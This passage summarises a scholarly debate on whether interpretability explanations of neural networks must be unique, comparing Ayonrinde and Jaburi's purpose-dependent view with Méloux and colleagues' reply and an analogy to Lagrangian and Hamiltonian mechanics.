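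Ayonrinde and Jaburi also think that the best explanation depends on the purpose, even if the ideal explanation is unique. Guaranteeing safety, for example, may require more detail than roughly steering a network. Méloux and colleagues agree that a practical goal may not require a unique explanation, but they count two explanations as incompatible only if both have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, so a difference in purpose can't explain the disagreement. They compare this with classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe motion in different terms but make identical predictions.
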